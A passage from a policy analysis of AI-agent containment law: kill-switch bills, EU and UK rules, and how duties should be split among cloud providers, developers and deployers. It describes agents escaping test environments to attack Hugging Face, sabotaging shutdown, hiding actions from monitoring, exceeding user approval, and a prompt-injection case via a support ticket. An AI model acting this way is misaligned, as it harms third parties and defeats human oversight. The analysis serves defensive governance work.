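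Under the draft bill, the department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable individual capabilities and move dependent services to a backup. The final rules could leave these steps out, although the news agency Anadolu describes them as requirements. The department would publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but these are due 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to meet the binding rules for three months before the standards appeared.

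In an emergency, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions, or another proportionate step. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials could check compliance through an audit or inspection. According to Anadolu, the government would get no direct access to the company's servers and no switch of its own.

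A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department ruled on it. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue test could owe a full year's revenue from the technology after defying an order for 25 days. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company fixed them within 30 days of discovering them.

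Rep. Ted Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, which may improve his chances of getting a vote later, but the outcome would still depend partly on Republicans and the president.

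### A cloud that hosts another company's model

The definition in the draft act covers companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earn enough from it, whether or not they developed it. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), instead describes the act as applying to "developers of the most powerful AI systems".

Through its Bedrock service, AWS runs copies of other companies' models in accounts that those companies cannot access, and it sells customers access to the models through a programming interface. AWS would appear to meet the first two tests for any model above the $100 million threshold.

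The revenue test is less clear because the required $500 million must come from "such technology", which could mean each model separately or all covered models together. A cloud company that earned $300 million from each of two large models made by other firms would meet the test only if revenue from both models is counted together.

A cloud company could also argue that a hosted model is the developer's technology, not the host's, because the duty is to be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". This argument seems weak, because the bill defines covered companies by what they operate, and on Bedrock only AWS can directly stop the copies. The better reading is that a large enough host is covered even if it did not develop the model. But the department would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so it could settle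 the question either way.

Even a host covered by the bill would have duties only over the model. In the one-cloud arrangement, AWS would need to be able to stop the model from answering, but the bill does not mention cutting the agent's network connections, revoking its credentials or freezing its virtual machine. A program the agent had already started could keep running. The order to preserve evidence covers the model's weights and telemetry but does not clearly cover the memory of the machine where the agent worked.

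The result may differ for a ready-made agent service. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software and hardware that operate autonomously by using AI, so an order to shut down such a service could include its harness. The bill could also cover a company that sells a coding agent built on another firm's model, if the company earned $500 million from the agent. A company that only rents out the sandbox would have a good argument that it does not operate the agent.

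When one cloud provider hosts the model and another provides the agent's machine, the department would send its order to the model's host, and the provider of the agent's machine would have no duty. Anthropic operates the model in Claude Platform on AWS, so the order would clearly go to Anthropic, even when the model runs on Amazon's hardware.

The bill mostly does not cover the self-run arrangement. The cloud provider rents out the server but does not operate the model, and a customer that uses the model only for its own business does not offer it to others. Lieu seems mainly concerned with closed-weight models. In an August interview, reproduced in his office's *AI kill switch bill* (2026), he said the matter was urgent because of unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". However, the draft does not exempt open-weight models, and a company that sold access to one could meet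 all three tests.

### Which incidents would trigger an order

The draft lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

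Only the second kind requires harm. The department could therefore act early, but it could also face many incidents. A model that gives a misleading account of a failed task might be hiding an action from monitoring, and developers often see such behaviour. The requirement for a proportionate response would limit the orders, but companies would still have to report each incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

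The attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill but might not qualify as a covered incident, which has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Both Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast point this out. A government lawyer could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym fits that phrase well.

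The exclusion covers most of the incidents that made containment a political issue. The break-ins from Irregular's environment, AISI's exercise and the Medicare breach all happened during tests. A narrower exclusion could cover only tests that stay within their authorised systems. Developers could still try to make a model misbehave without having to report each time they succeeded.

The agent that removed someone from a waiting list was not being tested, but its case does not fit the bill's terms well either. The harm was small, and the agent was pursuing the user's goal, though by means the user had not approved.

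### Other bills in Congress

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting.

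Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee proposal as another delay. Despite the objection, the bill could still go through the ordinary procedure.

Lieu's thresholds partly answer Paul's question. A small company selling prescription software would not earn $500 million from it and would have no duty to build anything. But if its software used a covered model, shutting down that model would also stop the software. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to prepare a backup.

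The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of these bills aimed mainly at organisations that have agents running on their networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported the bill, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 3 September. Under the bill, NIST would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access at any moment, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office.

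Federal agencies and their contractors would have to include these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies. The large cloud providers all sell to the government, so they would probably build the necessary features and could offer them to everyone, but the bill would not require private customers to turn them on. Its early supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell products for some of this work.

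The FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Commerce Department more power. Developers would have to undergo audits and assessments that depend on their revenue and resources. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue such an order before an incident, whereas Lieu's bill requires one to have occurred. But the order would be directed at the developer, with no obvious duty for the owner of the machines.

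The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan circulated a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no matching bill text had followed. As the outlet describes them, neither version clearly prevents a state from requiring a cloud provider to maintain shutdown equipment.

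Gottheimer and Lawler introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to models before release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. Developers could generally deploy a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. The bill does not regulate sandboxes, though a review could find that a model is good at breaking out of them.

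### Voluntary commitments

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, the president signed an order setting up a framework for developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the order "a full circle", as Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order 17 months earlier, on his first day in office.

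On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the matter. The accord has no legal force, so the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it or use it to order a shutdown.

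Of the three largest cloud providers, only Google has signed the accord. The other two, Amazon and Microsoft, run a large share of the world's agents on their machines. If a developer includes its shutdown procedure in an outside audit, the auditor could check whether it works. If the developer rents its computers, that check would need the cloud company's cooperation, which the accord does not require.

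### California's vetoed duty on computing clusters

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required something much closer to a containment duty. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was mainly about developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that met three conditions:

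- Network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them within a data centre.
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.
- Developers could use them to train AI.

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^16 operations per second, would have been enough. At full speed, they would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The bill covered models trained with more operations than that if training also cost more than $100 million.

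The operator needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The procedures had to provide for the following:

1. Collecting the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number.
2. Assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Checking the information again before each use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power.
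4. Keeping the internet addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access.
5. Keeping records of these steps for seven years and giving them to the state's attorney general on request.
6. Having the capability to promptly shut down all resources that the customer was using "to train or operate models".

The words "or operate" extended the last duty beyond training. If a customer had rented a whole cluster to train a model and then run agents, the cloud company would have needed a way to shut down all of that work, even if the company could not read any of it. Lieu's bill mostly leaves out this self-run arrangement.

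The section would not have covered most agents, because a customer with one microVM, or even a few hundred servers, would not have had enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also required only a full shutdown, and did not require the company to be able to cut network access or preserve evidence. The customer records would have helped trace an attack only if the agent ran in a large enough cluster.

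The section gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general could sue an operator that broke the rules and ask a court for an injunction. Fines for cluster operators were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His objection applies strongly to the cluster section if that section is meant to contain agents, because the damage an agent can do depends more on what it can access than on how much computing power the customer rents.

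A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 kept none of the earlier bill's duties on computing clusters, so it doesn't require a cloud company that only rents out machines to build anything.

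### Knowing who the customer is

The federal government also tried to make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names, so a January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write verification rules. The department published a proposal three years later. It would have required providers to collect customers' names, addresses, contact information, payment details and IP addresses, verify the identities of foreign customers, and certify each year that they were doing so. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same.

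The second part of the proposal, based on Biden's 2023 AI order, would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with cyber-attacks. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reporting requirement. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The identity checks were based on the separate 2021 order and could have gone ahead, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule for either part.

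Even a final rule would have had a limited effect on agents. It would have helped a provider find out whose agent was attacking someone if the customer was foreign, but in the Hugging Face case the responsible company was American. The department could also have prohibited or restricted accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries to exclude customers known to be dangerous. The rule would not have required providers to build anything that could stop an agent within minutes.

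### British data centres

British law already regulates the security of cloud services under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend this regulation to data centres. It would generally cover those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the building only for its own work. After a significant incident, the operator would have to send the regulator a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Fines for serious violations could reach £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

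The bill also lets a minister direct a regulated company to act against certain threats to national security, with higher fines for refusing. Such a direction could in principle include disconnecting a customer or switching off machines. The power is aimed at compromised network and information systems, so it suits an agent that has taken over part of a data centre, but may not suit one that is using its rented server normally while attacking somebody else.

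The government refused amendments to the bill that would have made data centres install shutdown equipment and hold exercises. Most data centres can already turn off their own power, so requiring only the equipment might have changed little. A minister's power to give directions does not ensure that anyone has practised following them. Exercises would have shown whether an operator could receive an order at night, identify the right machines and stop them without cutting off everyone else in the building.

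Ministers also have a power of last resort under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the government can make emergency regulations, which may prohibit activities and take control of property. A severe AI incident could probably meet this test. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after at most 30 days, though the government can make new ones. But as with a direction under the new bill, the government could use only the means of shutdown that a data centre already had.

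### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, including through simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and provide adequate cyber security for the models and their physical infrastructure.

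The last duty relates most directly to hardware. A developer that runs its model in a rented data centre is still responsible for the security of that infrastructure, so it must obtain suitable commitments from the cloud company. The duty mainly protects the model against theft and tampering. It does not clearly cover the separate machine where a customer's agent runs commands, particularly in the two-cloud arrangement, where the developer may not know which provider owns that machine.

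A cloud company that offers another firm's model does not normally become its developer under the Act. It could become a developer by heavily modifying the model or by putting its own model on the market, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also do. The Act's test therefore differs from the one in Lieu's bill, which depends on who operates the model.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the procedure was not designed to stop an agent within minutes. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

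The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these articles gives a signatory two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cyber security breach, compared with 15 days in Lieu's bill. However, the AI Act has a similar gap for tests, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

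Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people supervising a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. This requirement was postponed in 2026 and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. The stop button is also part of the AI system, so a cloud provider has no duty to provide one that works from outside the customer's software.

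### NIS2 and the ban on general monitoring

Cloud and data-centre companies have their own security duties under NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that member states implement through national law. They must take proportionate measures to manage risks to their systems, handle incidents, control access and test whether the measures work. A more detailed 2024 regulation requires them to divide their networks into zones and to log and monitor activity. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

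National authorities can inspect a large provider and give it binding instructions. The maximum fine for the most important providers must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 helps most when an agent breaks out of its virtual machine and threatens the provider's systems or other customers. Its requirements are less clear when the provider's own systems are intact. In July, an OpenAI agent used a sandbox belonging to one of Modal's customers as a base for its attack on Hugging Face, while Modal's platform remained secure. Under NIS2, a company in Modal's position could argue that its security measures had worked and that its customer was responsible for handling the incident. An authority might disagree, because the directive mentions limiting the effects of incidents on other services.

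EU law also limits how closely providers can be required to monitor their customers. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids any general obligation on intermediary services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. This covers cloud computing, which the Act counts as a hosting service. A national law requiring cloud companies to decrypt all customers' traffic to look for misbehaving agents would therefore probably be unlawful.

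The ban allows other controls. An authority can still order a provider to act in a specific case, and a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. Providers can also cap bandwidth or block outbound connections the customer hasn't listed without searching anyone's content. A duty to scan the destinations of all customers' traffic for suspicious patterns is harder to classify, because the provider would be looking for signs of illegal activity even though it read no content.

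The EU legislature could write an exception to the monitoring ban, but the exception would have to respect fundamental rights. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made a social network filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and at its own expense. The court relied on the earlier version of the ban, users' privacy and freedom of information, and the company's freedom to conduct a business. A requirement to monitor only certain agents, for a limited period and with the customer's knowledge, would be more likely to survive such a challenge than one that covered every rented machine.

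## Which company should carry which duty

No law yet settles who must contain an agent, so companies divide the work through contracts and conflicting published guidance. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI* compares documents from Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic and two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and CoSAI. Only two of the five assign responsibility for an agent's identity, and they divide it differently. Microsoft holds the customer responsible for the agent's actions, whichever type of service the customer rents. AWS leaves final responsibility with whoever assembles the system. The CSA wants every agent to have an owner who cannot delegate responsibility for it. CoSAI asks for one responsible party per component, but splits responsibility between provider and developer for the most autonomous agents.

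The article gives an example of how a failure can happen when no company takes responsibility for preventing it. A coding agent reads a support ticket that contains hostile instructions, then uses the programmer's access token to upload a change to GitHub. The company behind the harness is best placed to see the instructions, but its terms leave responsibility with the user. The MCP standard recommends that a person be able to refuse an agent's requests, but cannot enforce this. GitHub accepts the upload because the token is valid.

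### Who can act, and who knows enough

Four questions help decide which company should carry a duty: who can act, who knows enough to act well, who can act at the lowest cost, and who would otherwise avoid paying for the harm.

The ability to stop an agent and the knowledge of whether to stop it often belong to different companies. The provider of an agent's machine can cut its network connection even after the agent has taken over the operating system. But only the deployer knows whether the agent was supposed to delete a set of files. TecnoAndroid notes that even the model's developer cannot tell a malicious deletion from a routine one. In such cases, the company with the knowledge has to give instructions in advance to the company that can act.

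Contracts protect only the companies that sign them. OpenAI and its cloud company could agree on who would pay for a security failure, but Hugging Face would have no say in that agreement. A containment duty therefore has to protect outsiders as well as customers.

Giving every duty to one company would not work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company controls the whole chain from model to user, so that company would be liable for things it could not know about or control. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk onto end users who had little practical control over it.

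### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider" or "cheapest cost avoider". The Cato Institute describes the aim as discouraging violations of people's rights without discouraging productive activity. Society bears the cost of both the precautions and any remaining harm, so the best assignment of duties is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

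Suppose a cloud provider has 50,000 deployers as customers, and open network connections let the deployers' agents cause $20 million of harm a year. All figures here are invented.

| Who prevents the harm | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Each deployer builds its own block for $300 | $15 million | $8 million | $23 million |
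| The provider works out what each agent needs, at $1,000 per customer | $50 million | $4 million | $54 million |
| The provider blocks connections by default for $2 million, and each deployer spends $100 on listing exceptions | $7 million | $4 million | $11 million |

Dividing the work costs least because the provider can build one block for everyone and each deployer already knows what its agent needs. This prevents 80 per cent of the harm for $7 million, so it would not be worth the money if the total harm were below $8.75 million a year.

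Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, describe a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer, deployer, platform and user could each have prevented the harm, and reasonable people will disagree about who could have done so at the lowest cost. For unpredictable failures, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest looking to developers and deployers, who can build protections around the model. With agents, the cloud provider owns some of those protections, so it should be considered too.

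Lawmakers could instead make companies pay for harm and let them find the cheapest precautions themselves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute about this approach, which is whether a company should pay for harm its agent causes even if it was careful (strict liability) or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability could deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

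Liability also works only if the defendant can pay. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI is easy to identify and has a lot of money. But a start-up with $100,000 that causes $10 million of damage can lose only the $100,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to invest in prevention. Duties that apply before harm occurs are most useful for deployers like this start-up.

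### The case for cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. They give these companies four roles:

- Securing means protecting models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- Record keeping means retaining basic information about customers and their use of the machines.
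- Verifying means checking who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have reported.
- Enforcing means restricting customers who break the rules.

Cloud providers already measure customers' use for billing, and a few large providers serve many AI companies. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a provider can withdraw access immediately, as a bank can freeze an account.

Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and cutting off an account highly feasible. They think providers could probably recognise large training runs and large-scale inference, but can't currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. This limit affects their example closest to agent containment, an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. It matters less there because a provider that receives a credible complaint can quarantine the attacking virtual machine without knowing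 which model it uses.

The proposal focuses on customers with enough computing power to train or widely deploy the most advanced models, and it leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models. An ordinary agent in a single microVM would fall far below the threshold. However, Heim and colleagues also suggest that future thresholds for deployment could depend on a system's access to the outside world and its ability to act with little supervision, which are criteria that suit agents much better.

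In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had earlier proposed identity checks modelled on those used in banking. A customer wanting more than a set amount of computing power would have to identify its directors and owners and explain its purpose. The provider would verify the information, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government.

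In a footnote, they consider an AI agent that tries to rent computers for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. They want providers to ensure that a legitimate legal entity is behind any such request. The threshold for this check would have to be very low, because a copied harness needs only a small server if it calls a model hosted elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme in which providers log all use under verified identities and regulators inspect the records, but it too is mainly about training.

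### From computing power to agents' actions

Later work has tried to adapt these ideas to models already in use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could track when inference uses more computing power than the model's training did. It acknowledges that this is more intrusive than looking for training runs, because the provider has to learn something about what the customer is doing.

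Such a threshold would miss nearly every individual agent. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with one trillion parameters would have to process about 50 trillion tokens to match a training run of 10^26 operations. An agent using 10 million tokens a day would need more than 13,000 years to process that many.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers looking for unusual patterns of inference instead. This could work for tasks such as searching code for security flaws, which may use a lot of computing power, but the pattern might not stand out from ordinary heavy use.

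*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) focuses on what agents do. It proposes systems outside the agent that trace the agent's actions to a person or company, shape its interactions with others, and detect and remedy harm. These functions are much closer to containment than counting operations is, but a cloud provider does not have to run all of them.

The model's host could do part of the tracing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting distinctive text, called a canary, into material that an unknown agent will read. The model's vendor can then search its records for the canary to find the customer running the agent. In the paper's tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and a more elaborate kind kept working despite attempts to remove them. The method would have suited Hugging Face, which did not know whose agent had attacked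 it. It would not trace a customer running its own model, because no vendor would have the records.

Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with agents that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people cannot interpret. This is a reason to assign duties to companies that can impose fixed limits on agents, as well as to those that can monitor them.

### Four objections

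A cloud provider usually does not know what a customer's agent is for. Egan and Heim accept that a provider can ask customers about their purpose but may struggle to check the answer. The provider can enforce the deployer's list of approved destinations without knowing the agent's purpose, and the deployer can control what the agent does at each destination.

Inspection also threatens confidentiality. Ansari notes that privacy is a bigger problem for inference than for training, because monitoring individual queries directly affects users. Some customers do not want to trust the provider at all. Bodea and colleagues, for example, want an agent's sensitive data to stay secret even if the cloud infrastructure is compromised.

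Heim and colleagues reply that much of the useful information is already in billing and technical records. They also point out that privacy law generally protects individuals more than companies, and that their proposal covers only a few large companies. This second argument is weaker for agents, because their deployers include individuals and small businesses. Providers should therefore monitor only identities, destinations and traffic volumes, and leave content inspection to the deployer's own proxy.

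The objection about market power is more serious, since the largest cloud providers also develop models or sell agents. A provider could use a safety duty as an excuse to slow a competitor's agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) warns of "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" by platforms and suggests making them record technical reasons whenever they refuse an agent. Cloud providers could have the same obligation, with a fast appeal against refusals and a requirement to treat their own agents the same way. Governments can also abuse control over access to computing. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials could use it against companies the governing party dislikes.

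Finally, developers and deployers might take less care if they expect the cloud provider to catch their mistakes. The provider's duties should therefore add to theirs, and neither set of duties should excuse neglect of the other. A deployer that approves an unnecessary connection should be liable for the resulting harm even if the provider maintained its network perfectly. Heim and colleagues make the same argument about security, saying that a provider's protections could fail if its customers neglect their own.

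Even well-designed duties could push some customers to providers in other countries. Ansari concludes that regulation through cloud providers is necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run open-weight models elsewhere. Still, most of the containment failures of 2026 involved companies that regulators could easily reach.

### Banks, telephone companies, hosts and landlords

Banks are the model for customer identification. They check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. Egan and Heim draw lessons from the banks' experience. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also evaded the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting their payments. Compliance with financial crime rules cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the US in 2022.

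The comparison with banks works well for identity checks and much less well for monitoring. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can often stop or recover it. Encrypted network traffic reveals much less, and a cloud provider cannot recover a password that an agent has already sent.

Telephone companies carry calls without listening to them, and Heim and colleagues mention that some governments make communications companies retain records of customers' activity. This precedent supports a duty to record which customer used which network address. But a telephone company only connects the caller, while a cloud provider also runs the computer the agent works on. It is reasonable to expect more from the cloud provider because it can freeze the agent and preserve evidence.

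Internet hosts often have to act once they learn of illegal material, and laws on child sexual abuse material also require them to report it. A cloud provider could similarly have to investigate a credible complaint about an agent. The analogy fails when the harm is quick. A host can still remove an illegal file after reviewing it, but an agent may have finished deleting a database before anyone complains. Context also matters more with agents, since the same delete command can be routine or disastrous.

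The best comparison for a cloud provider's isolation and shutdown duties is a landlord's duty to protect a building from fire. A landlord can provide fire doors, alarms and sprinklers without knowing much about a tenant's business, and an inspector can test them. The tenant still has to store chemicals safely. A provider can likewise maintain microVMs, network blocks and a way to cut off an agent. But fire spreads mainly to nearby buildings, while an agent can attack a company on another continent without damaging its own host. A cloud customer can also start a hundred new machines in a minute, far faster than a tenant can open new offices. A provider's duties therefore have to cover outgoing traffic and all of the customer's machines.

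### Duties in the three arrangements

The tables below assign duties by role, and a company that has several roles takes on the duties of each. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend this approach because AI companies do not fit neatly into one category. Google, for example, is a cloud provider, a developer and a deployer.

In the one-cloud arrangement, the cloud provider hosts both the agent and the model:

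| Duty | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Fix flaws in the processor's protections | Offer a new microVM for each task and maintain the host | Disclose test results on the model's ability to escape | Turn isolation on and keep secrets outside |
| Egress control | Secure the firmware of any network cards it sells | Block connections by default and enforce the approved list | Document which connections its harness needs | Write the list and control actions at each destination |
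| Identity | Give each chip a key for attestation | Verify the customer and link traffic to the right account | Help investigators recognise its model's behaviour | Name a responsible person and give each agent its own credentials |
| Monitoring | Provide accurate hardware readings | Watch destinations and volume, and check use of the hosted model | Tell the host which signs of misuse to look for | Compare the agent's actions with its task |
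| Shutdown | Make sure reset functions work | Cut the network, freeze the machine and stop calls to the model | Withdraw a dangerous model version | Revoke outside credentials and say what is unsafe to interrupt |
| Reporting | Disclose hardware flaws | Report failures of its own controls and pass on complaints | Report dangerous behaviour seen across customers | Notify the people affected and the authorities |

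The chip maker's duties stay the same in the other arrangements. The table's entries for the two-cloud arrangement apply when the developer hosts its own model. If another cloud company hosts it, that company takes over the hosting duties.

| Duty | Provider of the agent's machine | Developer hosting the model | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Offer and maintain microVMs | Disclose test results; let deployers restrict where a key works | Keep the model key outside the microVM |
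| Egress control | Enforce the approved list, including the path to the model | Publish stable addresses for its service | Run a proxy that accepts only the deployer's own key |
| Identity | Link traffic to a customer | Link prompts to a customer and search for canaries | Give both companies the same label for each agent |
| Monitoring | Watch destinations and volume | Check prompts and replies for misuse | Combine both companies' records with the harness's log |
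| Shutdown | Cut the network and freeze the machine | Refuse the agent's key | Authorise both companies to act and revoke other credentials |
| Reporting | Warn the deployer and the model's host | Warn the deployer and the machine's provider | Notify the people affected and the authorities |

In the self-run arrangement, the developer has published the model's weights and has no control over the copy:

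| Duty | Cloud provider | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate the server from other customers | Publish escape tests with the weights | Run commands in microVMs on a different server |
| Egress control | Enforce the approved list and cap bandwidth | None | Write the list and inspect requests |
| Identity | Verify the customer before renting out the server | None | Name a responsible person |
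| Monitoring | Watch destinations and volume and accept complaints | None | Log prompts and actions outside the agent's reach |
| Shutdown | Cut the network or reset the server | None | Stop the model and preserve evidence |
| Reporting | Report serious harm if the customer does not respond | Publish newly discovered dangers | Notify the people affected and the authorities |

### The disputed assignments

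Identity is disputed because an agent often acts under a person's account. Microsoft gives agents their own identities, but according to TecnoAndroid, its system attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts on that user's behalf. Access rules written for the agent do not apply in those cases. The deployer should have to keep the agent's identity separate from the user's, since only the deployer knows which employees' accounts its agents are using. The cloud provider can then connect the agent's identity to its network records.

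Monitoring is hardest when an agent uses many services. TecnoAndroid cites figures from one group of organisations, where 60 per cent of agents running in two Claude products contacted at least two outside vendors in a month, and 47 per cent contacted three or more. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026), Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester says the industry has not fully solved how to govern agents across different clouds. In the tables, the deployer must combine the records because it chose the services and has accounts with all of them. A small deployer could pay another company to do this, but would remain responsible.

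When an agent runs on one company's machine and uses a model hosted by another, neither company should wait for the other in an emergency. The machine's provider should act first when it can, because cutting the network restricts the agent more than refusing its model key does. The model's host still has to refuse the key in case the agent has copied its harness elsewhere.

The developer has a small part in the self-run arrangement because, after publishing a model, it cannot withdraw the weights or see who is using them, so it could not meet a duty to shut down the copies. It can act mainly before publication, by testing what the model is able to do and deciding whether to release it. The cloud provider's identity check matters more here than in the other two arrangements because there is no model host to help.

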